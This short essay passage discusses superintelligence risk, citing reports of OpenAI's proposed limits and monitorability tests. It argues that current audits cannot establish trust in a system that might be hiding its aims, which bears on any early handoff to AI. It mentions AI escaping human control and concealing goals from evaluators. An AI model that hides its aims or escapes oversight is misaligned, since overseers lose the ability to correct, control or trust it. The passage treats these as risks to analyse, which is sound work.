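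InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They propose common limits, and monitorability would be the main test for passing the first one. Astra's results suggest that this test is getting harder to pass. OpenAI has also said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. That condition leaves open how anyone would know it was safe.

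People who favour an early handoff would weigh these doubts against the danger of waiting. That requires a believable estimate of how likely the lab's system is to be trustworthy. Current audits can't support an estimate like 90% for a system that might be hiding its aims, and the lab's estimate of what a reckless rival will do is probably no more reliable.
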